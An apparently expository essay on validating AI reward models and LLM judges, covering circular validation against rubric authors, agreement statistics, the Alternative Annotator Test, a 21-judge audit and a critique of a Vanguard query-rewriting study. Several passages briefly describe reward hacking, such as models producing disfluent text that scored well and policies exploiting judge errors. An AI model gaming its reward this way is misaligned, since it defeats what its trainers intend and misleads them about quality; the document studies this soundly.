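# Validating reward models against the experts who wrote their rules

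## How reward models are checked, and when the check is circular

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's outputs during training. The system, which researchers call the policy, produces an answer, the reward model gives it a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some reward models learn to score from examples of what people prefer, while others apply rules that people wrote.

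During training, the policy receives only the reward model's scores and has no contact with the people it will serve, so a lot depends on whether the scores measure the right thing. Builders usually address this by showing that the scores agree with the judgment of experts. Quite often, those experts wrote the reward model's rules or work with the people who did. High agreement then shows that the software applies the rules as their writers intended, but it doesn't show whether the rules are good.

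### How an expert's opinion becomes a score

The first rewards for generated text were crude. In the mid-2010s, researchers rewarded machine translations and summaries for sharing words with human-written texts. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that models learned to write disfluent text that scored well. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving the quality the reward stands for, or while making it worse. Later reward models learned from human preferences, and then from the judgments of other AI systems. Researchers did not always prioritize checking these models. Gehrmann notes that the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, contained no evaluation of its reward model.

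Many current systems use a rubric, a written list of requirements for scoring an output. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the standard formula. For a prompt x and a response y,

reward(x, y) = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w_K·s_K,

where s_k is the response's score on rubric item k and w_k is that item's weight. The item scores usually come from a judge, a language model that reads the response with the rubric in hand.

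*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the investment company Vanguard that trains a policy to rewrite a user's question so that a search engine finds documents that answer it. Experts scored roughly 100 pairs of question and rewrite 0, 1 or 2 for whether the retrieved documents answered the question. They explained each score on four points: whether the rewrite kept the information need, kept the important names and figures, made the question more specific, and was well formed. Those four points became the rubric items, with weights supplied by the experts. The judge gives each item 0, 1 or 2, and the program halves each score, multiplies it by the item's weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 (invented here for illustration) and item scores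 of 2, 1, 2 and 2, a rewrite earns 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.85 out of 1. Bansal and colleagues then blend this number with an automatic measure of whether the retrieved passages contain a known answer.

In training, the policy writes eight rewrites of each question. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each rewrite's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result sets how strongly the policy is pushed toward or away from that rewrite. If all eight rewrites get the same reward, the group doesn't change the policy. Bansal and colleagues wanted a graded score to avoid such ties. Under a pass/fail reward, 43% of groups of eight tie when the policy succeeds one time in ten.

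The subtraction also matters for validation because it removes only biases that affect all eight scores equally. An expert who marks everything harshly therefore does no damage, but if an expert's taste favors some answers over others, training will push the model toward those answers.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that two items with equal weights can contribute unequally to the reward, because a judge may separate good from bad responses by a wide margin on one item and a narrow margin on the other. Someone therefore has to check that the resulting reward is the one the expert intended.

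### Who does what

Four roles matter in such a check, and they are easy to confuse. The rule author is the person or group whose views the rubric expresses. The judge applies the rubric. The labeler supplies the reference labels, which are the human judgments used to check the reward model's scores. Stakeholders are the people who use, commission or are affected by the system, and stakeholder intent is what they want from it.

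In the Vanguard project, experts wrote the rules, a language model applied them, and the same experts supplied the labels.

The usual check compares the judge's scores with the reference labels. Stakeholders take no part in it, so their wishes enter only as the label supplier's guess. If the supplier also wrote the rules, the rubric already reflects the same guess. Circular validation is a check in which the rules and the reference labels come from the same person or from people who share an outlook.

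### Circularity comes in degrees

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske put reliability and validity on a single continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. Methods can be more or less independent, so any given check falls somewhere between the two.

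A check is closer to a test of reliability when the same person writes the rules and supplies the labels. Bansal and colleagues compare the judge's scores with what they call held-out labels, but the same experts produced the rubric and the labels from the same sample of pairs. An expert who thinks dropping a date ruins a query may mark such queries down and also write a rule about dates. But the labels record whether some documents answer a question, which leaves less room for taste than most things experts grade.

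A check within one team is slightly looser. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares deliberately biased judges with a baseline judge that had to be trustworthy. To check the baseline, two of the paper's authors scored responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, using the judge's rubrics and scoring guidelines. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale, and the paper concludes that the judge "accurately mirrors human judgment". The comparison shows only that two people and a model reached similar scores when given the same instructions. Someone who thought the rubric was terrible could have applied it and produced the same result. That agreement may well be good enough for a baseline used to measure added bias.

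A more independent check uses labels from strangers who share the rule author's training or profession. This removes one person's quirks but keeps the habits of the profession. Two physicians who have never met may have learned the same idea of what a careful answer looks like, and a patient may not share it. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that agreement among several human judges, model judges and other data raises confidence without proving that any one judge is valid. For qualities that depend on values or culture, they want researchers to describe the raters' demographics as well as their expertise.

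Language models used as judges can also judge alike, presumably because they learned from much the same text. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that model judges were consistent with one another, but each correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the averaged scores of three human annotators. Revising the rubric may not fix this. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model rewrote the rubric clauses that five judges disagreed about most. The judges then agreed with each other more than after edits to arbitrary clauses, but came no closer to agreeing with the human annotators.

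To avoid circularity in their experiment, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, have human annotators decide which verdict is correct and use models from three separate families to write, verify and judge the test items.

### Why new examples do not cure it

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to write or fit the rules on one set of outputs and test them on a held-out set. This guards against rules that fit accidents of the first set and fail on new outputs.

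A check can be circular even when the test answers are new. Suppose a physician writes a rubric for answers to patients and likes long lists of possible diagnoses, while the patients mostly want to know whether to go to the hospital tonight. If the same physician judges a thousand new answers, they will again prefer the long lists, and a reward model that has copied the preference will agree. The test confirms that the physician is consistent and that the model copied the preference well. Ten thousand more answers would measure the model's agreement with the physician more precisely, but wouldn't show whether the answers help patients.

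### The same problem in psychology, hiring and medicine

Psychologists study this problem under the name construct validity. A construct is the quality that a score is meant to measure, such as anxiety or good medical advice. A criterion is a measure used to check the test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that when no available criterion fully defines the construct, a correlation with one criterion cannot settle what a test measures. Their example is a test for "compulsive rigidity" based on whether a patient counts the dots in a figure, with a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If so, they wrote, "the criterion is no more valid than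 the test", and a correlation between the two shows only that both reflect some common factor.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick divided the ways a score can go wrong into two kinds, missing part of the construct and responding to things outside it. He also held that neither a single correlation with a purported yardstick nor expert approval of a test's content is enough to establish validity. A rubric has exactly those two kinds of support when its author approves of its items and its scores correlate with that author's labels.

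A shared source can inflate the agreement between two measures. Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another. Courtesy and honesty, two different traits, correlated 0.74 when classmates rated both, but classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

Personnel psychologists use the term criterion contamination when something irrelevant influences the measure that a test is checked against. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions. The rating may reflect the test score as much as the decisions, which would make the test look better than it is.

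The corresponding fault in medicine is incorporation bias, which arises when a test's result helps determine the reference diagnosis it is judged against. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the neurosurgeons had undoubtedly looked at the scans. This bias makes the scans seem more accurate than they are. They did poorly anyway, so the study's conclusion stood, and Worster and Carpenter observe that the bias really matters when a test looks excellent. Similarly, poor agreement with the rule author counts against a reward model even when the check is circular, but excellent agreement is much harder to interpret.

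### A numerical model

A little arithmetic shows how this works. Let T be how well an answer serves stakeholder intent, and let it vary across answers with variance 1. Let B be the rule author's slant, such as the physician's fondness for long lists, also with variance 1 and unrelated to T. Every act of scoring adds fresh noise with variance 0.5. Then

reward = T + B + noise,

author's label = T + B + new noise.

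Each has variance 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. They share T and B, so their covariance is 2. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, or 2/2.5 = 0.80, which most builders would be happy with. The reward and stakeholder intent share only T, so their correlation is 1/√2.5 = 0.63.

If the author has no slant, the reward and the label each have variance 1.5. Their correlation with each other (agreement) is 1/1.5 = 0.67, and the reward's correlation with intent (validity) is 1/√1.5 = 0.82. The slant therefore raised agreement from 0.67 to 0.80 but lowered validity from 0.82 to 0.63, so a company that chose between the two authors by agreement would hire the slanted one.

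Reducing noise does not improve validity much. If the builders average many labels from the slanted author, agreement rises to 0.89 but validity stays at 0.63. If they remove all noise from both sides, agreement is perfect and validity rises to 0.71.

The obvious remedy is an outside rater. Suppose this rater wants what stakeholders want but has their own slant, which is unrelated to B and also has variance 1.

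| The reward's correlation with | Author has the slant | Author has no slant |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder intent | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| The same author's labels | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| An outside rater with an unrelated slant | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| An outside rater whose slant has covariance 0.5 with the author's | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The unrelated outsider ranks the two rewards correctly, 0.40 against 0.52. Both scores look low, and a builder who saw 0.40 next to the author's 0.80 might wrongly blame the outsider. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) describe the same pattern for medical tests in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. A test looks worse than it is when its errors are unrelated to those of an imperfect reference, and tends to look better than it is when the two make the same errors. In one study of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 had whooping cough and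 a genetic test found 10 of them, or 37%. Measured against bacterial culture, which caught only 8 of the 27, the genetic test appeared to find 62.5% of cases, because the two methods tended to miss the same patients.

In the table's last row, the outsider's slant has covariance 0.5 with the author's, as it might between two members of one profession. The slanted reward then scores 0.60 and the clean one 0.52, so the order reverses. In this model, the reversal happens once the covariance passes about 0.29, which is not a lot of shared outlook. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a National Research Council report on how the US military measures job performance, warns of the same problem with hiring tests. Contamination of the performance measure used to judge the tests is most serious when it correlates with the tests themselves, and it can make one test look more valid and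 another less so.

These variances are only an illustration. If the slant had variance 0.1, agreement would be 0.69 and validity 0.79, a difference that would worry few people. But you can't tell from the agreement figure how large the slant is. If T had variance 2 and the author had no slant, agreement would also be 0.80, and validity would be 0.89. If the labels contained only slant, with variance 2, agreement would still be 0.80, but validity would be zero. Telling these cases apart takes information that doesn't come from the author.

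### In defense of asking the author

The usual check is still necessary. A judge can misread an item, or the weights can misfire in the way described above, and then the reward matches nobody's view. Comparing scores with the rule author's own labels is an easy way to catch this before training starts, and Bansal and colleagues offer it as a guard against a misspecified reward. A builder who skipped this step and went straight to patients or customers would not know whether a bad result came from bad rules or from a reward that didn't follow them.

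Sometimes it is also sufficient. Cronbach and Meehl allowed that a practical operation can supply an unquestionable criterion, when people accept it as the definition of what they want to measure. An editor who writes a rubric for a magazine's house style can hardly be wrong about house style. Some of what companies ask of their AI systems is like this. Gehrmann points out that a reward model may have to score whether a system properly refuses undesired requests, and that the answer depends on the application and on the policies that govern it. Where the company's decision settles what counts as a proper refusal, fidelity to the company is the whole of the task. (Whether the company decided well is a fair question, but a different one.)

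A more ambitious version of the defense is that a measure first accepted because it agreed with people's judgment can later prove better than that judgment. Cronbach and Meehl call this the bootstraps effect. People first valued the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and the Binet intelligence scale because it roughly agreed with schoolteachers. Later, people came to trust the instruments over those judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists looked for what was distorting the teachers' view. A rubric that starts as a copy of an expert's judgment might likewise become a better guide than the expert.

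That can happen, but agreement alone was not enough for the thermometer. People came to trust it over touch because it gave nearly the same melting points every time and its readings tracked the pressure of a gas. Neither fact depends on how things feel. In reward-model terms, these were independent criteria, meaning evidence about the construct that does not rest on the rule author's judgment. A rubric checked only against its author's judgment lacks such evidence.

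So the defense depends on whether the expert who wrote the rules could be wrong. An editor can hardly be wrong about house style, but a physician can be wrong about which answers help patients, and a teacher about which explanations help students learn, because the expert doesn't decide what happens to the patient or student afterward. Vanguard's search system falls somewhere in between. Its experts' labels partly define a good rewrite, but Bansal and colleagues also measured how often the right passage appeared among the top three results, which doesn't depend on the experts' opinion of a rewrite. That rate improved by up to 6% over training with sparse rewards. The improvement is still weak evidence for the rubric in particular, because the automatic part of the reward already gave the policy credit for retrieving passages that contain the answer.

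## What agreement statistics measure

The last section used correlation to measure agreement, which suits scores on a continuous scale. Judges often give coarser verdicts, such as a pass or a fail on one rubric item, and builders then choose among half a dozen other statistics. The same verdicts can look excellent under one statistic and worthless under another.

### How 90% agreement can mean nothing

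Percent agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same label. It is hard to interpret, because two people who mark answers by flipping coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement the raters would reach by chance if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

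Suppose an expert and a judge mark the same 100 answers on one rubric item. The table gives three invented cases and some coefficients explained below.

| | Even split | Mostly passes | Judge passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass the answer | 45 | 90 | 95 |
| Only the expert passes it | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the judge passes it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail it | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 95% |
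| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Suppose an expert and a judge agree on 90 of 100 answers. If each passes 50, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. If each passes 95, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly more than their actual agreement of 0.90, and kappa drops to −0.05. In the second case, the expert and the judge each fail five answers, but they have no failed answers in common. A judge that passed everything without reading it would have a higher percent agreement, 95%.

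Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The paper *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that it tends to appear when more than about 60% of cases have the same label, and recommends a different coefficient.

For a reward model, though, the low kappa is informative. A rubric item affects training only when it separates some answers from others, so the judge must be able to tell which answers fail, and in the second column it can't. But five failures are very few, and the same judge might do well on a sample with fifty. The sensible response to a low kappa on a lopsided sample is to collect more failing answers rather than switch to a statistic that gives a higher score.

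### The other coefficients

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which makes it more lenient. With two labels, p_e = 2π(1 − π), where π is the pass rate averaged over both raters. (With Q labels, p_e is the sum of π(1 − π) over the labels, divided by Q − 1.) In the second column, π is 0.95, so p_e is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, computed both coefficients for clinicians diagnosing personality disorders. For one pair of raters and one diagnosis, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757. The team, which included Gwet, prefers AC1 because it stays closer to percent agreement. But the coefficients are meant to correct percent agreement, and in the table's last column, a judge that passes everything gets an AC1 of 0.95.

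Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 is twice the number of answers to which both raters gave that label, divided by the two raters' combined uses of it. In the second column, F1 is 180/190 = 0.95 for passes and 0 for fails, which averages to 0.47. Macro-F1 does not correct for chance, so a judge that passes everything can still score just under 0.5.

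Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among all the raters and answers. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels. With two raters and simple categories, alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa, but alpha pools the raters' labels, whereas kappa keeps each rater's pass rate separate. As a result, kappa can be higher for two raters who differ more in how many answers they pass. For example, suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 answers. Kappa is 0.13 if they pass 60 and 70 answers, but 0.26 if they pass 60 and 30.

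Many rubrics use graded scores, and there a near miss should cost less than a reversal. Weighted kappa handles this:

κ_w = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement) / (weighted chance disagreement)

The most common weight is the squared distance between the two scores. Suppose two raters use the scores 0, 1 and 2 equally often and agree on 90% of answers. Plain kappa is 0.85. Kappa with squared weights is 0.925 if every disagreement is by one point, but 0.70 if every disagreement is between 0 and 2. Krippendorff's alpha can use the same kind of distance.

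The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between answers:

ICC = answer variance / (answer variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Rater variance measures how much raters differ in overall harshness. If an expert gives four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the judge gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10, their ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.77 because the judge scores every answer two points higher. A second version, the ICC for consistency, leaves out rater variance and is 1 here. A constant difference does no harm in the kind of training described earlier, so the consistency version is the relevant one there. If a company also requires a minimum score before release, the two points matter a great deal.

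No single coefficient calculated across a whole rubric can show which items the judges disagree on. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, had two language models judge AI agents' answers to clinical questions, one rubric item at a time. The judges agreed on 90% of 1,772 item decisions, with a kappa of 0.79 and an AC1 of 0.80. But one judge applied the penalty for citing an irrelevant source to 43% of the answers, and the other to 1%. The penalty is four points, on rubrics that offer 10 to 12 points in total.

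On the benchmark's main set of answers, agreement was even higher, at 94%. Yet among the four agents, three pairs had a clear winner under one judge and none did under the other. Without the penalty, no pair had a clear winner under either judge. An agreement coefficient counts every decision equally, but a reward multiplies each decision by its weight, so a rare disagreement over a heavily weighted item can change which answers win.

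### What the cut-offs rest on

The best-known scale for judging whether a kappa is high enough comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These boundaries were their personal opinion, and they offered no evidence for them. Joseph Fleiss later proposed an equally arbitrary scale on which anything above 0.75 is excellent.

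Krippendorff's rule is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below 0.667. This is also a convention, though a more careful one. The required alpha is supposed to rise with the harm a wrong conclusion would cause, and 0.80 is a default for researchers who don't know how great that harm would be.

A fixed cut-off also means different things in different settings. If two raters are each right 85% of the time and the labels are equally common, kappa is about 0.49 (moderate) with two labels and 0.66 (substantial) with five. Changing the coefficient has the same effect, as with the personality-disorder ratings above, which are moderate by kappa and substantial by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) advises against using the Landis and Koch labels for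 AC1.

These cut-offs also don't account for reward hacking. A judge that errs on 5% of ordinary answers may err on a much larger share of the answers a policy learns to write.

### The human ceiling

Experts disagree with each other, so a judge should not be expected to agree perfectly with any one of them. Researchers therefore compare judge-expert agreement with expert-expert agreement, which they treat as a ceiling. Gumus cites a medical benchmark in which a jury of language models reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians.

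A model can agree with the average of several experts better than the experts agree with each other, even if it is as noisy as they are. Suppose each expert's score is a view that all the experts share, with variance 1, plus personal noise, also with variance 1. Two experts then correlate at 1/2 = 0.50. A judge with the same shared view and the same amount of noise also correlates at 0.50 with any one expert, but at 0.63 with the average of four, because averaging cuts the experts' noise variance to a quarter. A builder who reports 0.63 next to 0.50 will seem to have a superhuman judge, but the gap arises only because the judge was compared with an average and the experts with each other.

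A judge can also exceed the ceiling by being less noisy than the experts. A judge with no noise correlates at 0.71 with one expert and 0.89 with the average of four. That is a real advantage if the experts' noise consists of lapses of attention. But averaging removes only the noise and keeps any slant the experts share, as with the slanted author earlier.

To compare the judge fairly with each human, a researcher has to measure both against the same panel, leaving that human out of it.

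### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labeled. It goes as follows:

1. Leave one human out. On each item, work out how well the model's label matches the remaining humans' labels, and how well the left-out human's label does. For categories, the match is the share of the remaining humans who gave the same label. For numbers, it is based on the squared distance from their scores.
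2. Compute the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the left-out human, and the share on which the human matches at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the human's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of hiring people. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
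4. Repeat for every human, with a correction for running several tests at once.
5. If the model beats at least half of the humans, it passes.

Suppose three experts mark an answer pass, pass and fail, and the model marks it pass. If we leave out the third expert, the model agrees with both remaining experts and the third expert agrees with neither, so the model wins the item. If we leave out the first expert instead, the model and that expert each agree with one of the remaining two, so the item is a tie.

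Because of the allowance, a model can pass while matching the panel somewhat less well than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues defend this because the model is much cheaper. That is reasonable for labeling a research dataset, but less obviously so for a reward, because training pushes the policy toward outputs that exploit the remaining errors.

On nine of the ten datasets tested, at least one of six models from 2024 and earlier passed with some form of prompting, but the results depended heavily on what the model had to judge. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features of color and struggled with features of shape, such as asymmetry. On replies to queer teenagers seeking support, every model passed on sensitivity, and every model failed on four of the other nine qualities.

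Calderon and colleagues also prove that a judge gets a perfect score if it always gives the panel's majority label or mean score, because on every item it then matches the remaining humans at least as well as the left-out human does. So by this test, the best possible judge reproduces the panel's collective opinion.

Unbalanced labels are a problem for this test too. On a set of news summaries, the small model Mistral-v3 scored higher than five others on the test's own measure, though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. The experts had given 89% of the summaries the top mark for consistency, and Mistral-v3 gave the top mark about as often. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always gave the top mark would pass, and they suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

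Often there is only one expert. For this case they propose recruiting non-experts and comparing how closely the model and each non-expert match the expert's labels, which count as correct. If the expert also wrote the rules, a pass shows that the model imitates the author better than, say, a student does. This may be useful, but the check is as circular as before.

They warn that researchers could misuse the procedure by deliberately choosing weak annotators for the model to beat. They say the single-expert version cannot fully prevent this, and they ask researchers to describe the annotators, publish the labels and report how well the humans agreed with each other. Those disclosures would reveal a careless panel more easily than one whose members are too much alike. Three colleagues who wrote a rubric together will agree closely, and a judge applying their rubric may well pass.

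### An audit of 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes report what may be the largest check of this kind. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 language models from nine providers. Each model judged which of two responses was better, using pairs from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labeled by human experts according to preference, JudgeBench has 350 items labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected response. The researchers measured agreement with the labels. They also repeated items three to five times to measure consistency, and swapped the order of the responses to see whether position affected the verdict.

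On MT-Bench, percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 85% agreement. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, and by their formula 85% agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because their percent agreement leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie and kappa includes them. If humans called a quarter of the pairs ties and the judge never did, 85% agreement on the others would give a kappa of 0.42. So the MT-Bench gap partly reflects a real failing, since the judges seem to pick winners where people saw none, and partly results from computing the two statistics on different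 pairs.

The audit also includes an example of the prevalence problem. The standard software for RewardBench always shows the chosen response first, so every item has the same correct label, and kappa is exactly 0 for every judge, however accurate. After the researchers randomized the order, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

Consistency was a poor guide to quality, because a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent. Among the judges tested for reliability on repeated items, the small model Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992. It also had the worst position bias, favoring one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same problem to a lesser degree.

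Rankings also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, so small differences moved a judge several places, but they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. A judge can apparently be good at predicting which answer people prefer but bad at telling which answer is correct.

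Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge report kappa or alpha, swap positions, repeat the runs, and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. The last recommendation comes closest to addressing circular validation, because whether code or a proof is correct doesn't depend on an annotator's taste. The others improve the measurement of agreement but don't test whether the labels are any good.

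### The labels are right by assumption

Every coefficient in the table above stays the same if the expert and the judge trade places, so none of them can be used to tell which one is correct. Researchers decide that beforehand by choosing the expert's labels as the reference, and then count every disagreement as the judge's error.

This matters most when different groups of people give different labels. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied about 9,000 chatbot replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. One behavior they looked for was endorsement, in which the reply agrees with the person's account of what happened or who is to blame. Two language-model judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters, but lay raters did not, and their majority vote caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had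 identified.

Chi and colleagues take the clinicians' ratings as the reference and conclude that ordinary people have a blind spot. If the lay ratings were the reference, the same data would show clinicians and models finding endorsement where most readers see none. The first reading is more plausible, since a person in distress may not notice that a sympathetic reply is taking their side. But the models' agreement with the clinicians can't establish it, because both may be applying the same clinical idea of what a supportive reply should do. Testing it would require evidence of how people fared after receiving these replies, such as whether their quarrels got worse.

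## Three systems fitted to one person's judgments

If a builder treats someone's labels as correct, only evidence from other sources can reveal mistakes in them. Vanguard's search project, a study of reward design at Sony AI and an evaluation tool called EvalGen each fitted a scoring system to the judgments of one person or a small group. Each also produced some evidence beyond agreement with those people, though its builders didn't always emphasize that evidence.

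### Were Vanguard's labels held out?

In the Vanguard project, the experts' explanations of about 100 graded query rewrites became a four-item rubric. Before training the policy on this rubric, the team compared the judge's scores with the experts' labels. Bansal and colleagues offer that comparison as the reason to trust the rubric.

They call the labels in that comparison held-out. But their method section says that the comparison uses "the same stratified set" of pairs that the experts had graded at the start, and an appendix gives a single sample of 100 pairs three jobs. The experts' explanations of those pairs became the rubric, the 100 labels are the standard for checking the judge, and the same labels supply examples for the judge's prompt. The paper describes no second sample and no split of the first. So these labels were not held out in the usual sense. At best, the team set the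 overall grades aside while it wrote the rubric from the explanations. (The prompt printed in the paper describes each score in words and contains no example pairs, so the overlap may be smaller than the appendix suggests.)

It is hard to tell how much this matters, because the paper gives neither an agreement figure for the check nor the number of experts who took part. The judge had to separate strong rewrites from weak ones and rank them in the experts' order, which is fairly easy on a sample chosen to include both very good and very bad rewrites. The weak group also included exact copies of the user's question. This is odd because, in the later results, the unchanged question put an answer in the top three results 71.9% of the time, compared with 67.9% for rewrites by a prompted language model.

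The check has one strength, which is that the judge has to predict a search result it isn't given. The experts saw the retrieved passages and the known answer before they graded a rewrite, whereas the judge gets only the question and the rewrite. High agreement on fresh pairs would therefore have been evidence that the judge can make this prediction, and another hundred labels would have been enough for a proper test.

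The questions were also about general knowledge, not investing. They came from Natural Questions, a public collection of questions that people typed into Google. The experiments used a general-purpose pilot rubric, which the team would replace with the experts' own rubric in a specialist field. The pilot rubric gives a weight of 0.35 to keeping the information need, 0.25 to names and figures, 0.25 to specificity, and 0.15 to good form.

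### Which of the outside checks overlap with the reward

Bansal and colleagues tested the trained policy on about 9,000 further questions. Recall@3 is the share of questions for which an answer appears in the top three results. MRR@3, the mean reciprocal rank, also accounts for position, so a question scores 1 if the highest-ranked answer is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third and 0 otherwise.

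Both measures overlap heavily with the reward, which is

reward = a × retrieval term + (1 − a) × rubric score,

with a set to 0.85, 0.70 or 0.55. The retrieval term gives each passage that contains the known answer a credit of 1/log₂(rank + 1), adds up the credits, divides by 2.13 (the most that three passages can earn) and caps the result at 1. A single answer in first place earns 0.47, and one in third place earns 0.23. Two automatic checks, on whether the rewrite keeps the question's words and is cleanly written, can then reduce the term. Recall@3 and MRR@3 look for the same known answers near the top of the same kind of list.

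| Reward used in training | Recall@3 | MRR@3 | Mean score from outside judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the user's question, unchanged) | 71.91% | 0.6296 | not reported |
| Hit or miss | 67.96% | 0.5885 | not reported |
| Retrieval term only | 71.94% | 0.6296 | 0.7432 |
| Retrieval term 85%, rubric 15% | 74.00% | 0.6551 | 0.7551 |
| Retrieval term 70%, rubric 30% | 73.62% | 0.6499 | 0.7554 |
| Retrieval term 55%, rubric 45% | 73.92% | 0.6555 | 0.7548 |

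The advertised gain of 6 percentage points is over the hit-or-miss reward, which produced a policy that did worse than leaving the question unchanged. The gain over the unchanged question is about 2 points. The hit-or-miss run also lacked a feature the other runs had, which replaced any group of eight rewrites whose rewards all tied.

The comparison with the policy trained on the retrieval term alone is much better evidence for the rubric than the headline figure. That policy was trained on nearly what the test measures, yet it did no better than the unchanged question, possibly because the automatic check on wording makes copying the question a safe choice. Adding the rubric raised Recall@3 by about 2 points, which the retrieval credit can't easily explain because both policies received it. Each setting had only one training run, but the three rubric weights gave results within 0.4 points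 of each other.

In another comparison, which reduces the overlap, the team trained some policies with credit for any answer in the top ten, then tested them on the top three. The policy without the rubric fell to 69.0%, while those with it stayed at about 73.6%.

The team also had two language models from other families rate the final answers, which a separate model wrote from the retrieved passages. Neither judge had the rubric, and their ratings rose slightly when training included it. The judges had no part in the reward, but they had the known answers, so their ratings favor a policy that finds the same passages the retrieval term rewards. Bansal and colleagues count three independent measures here, but one is the average of the other two.

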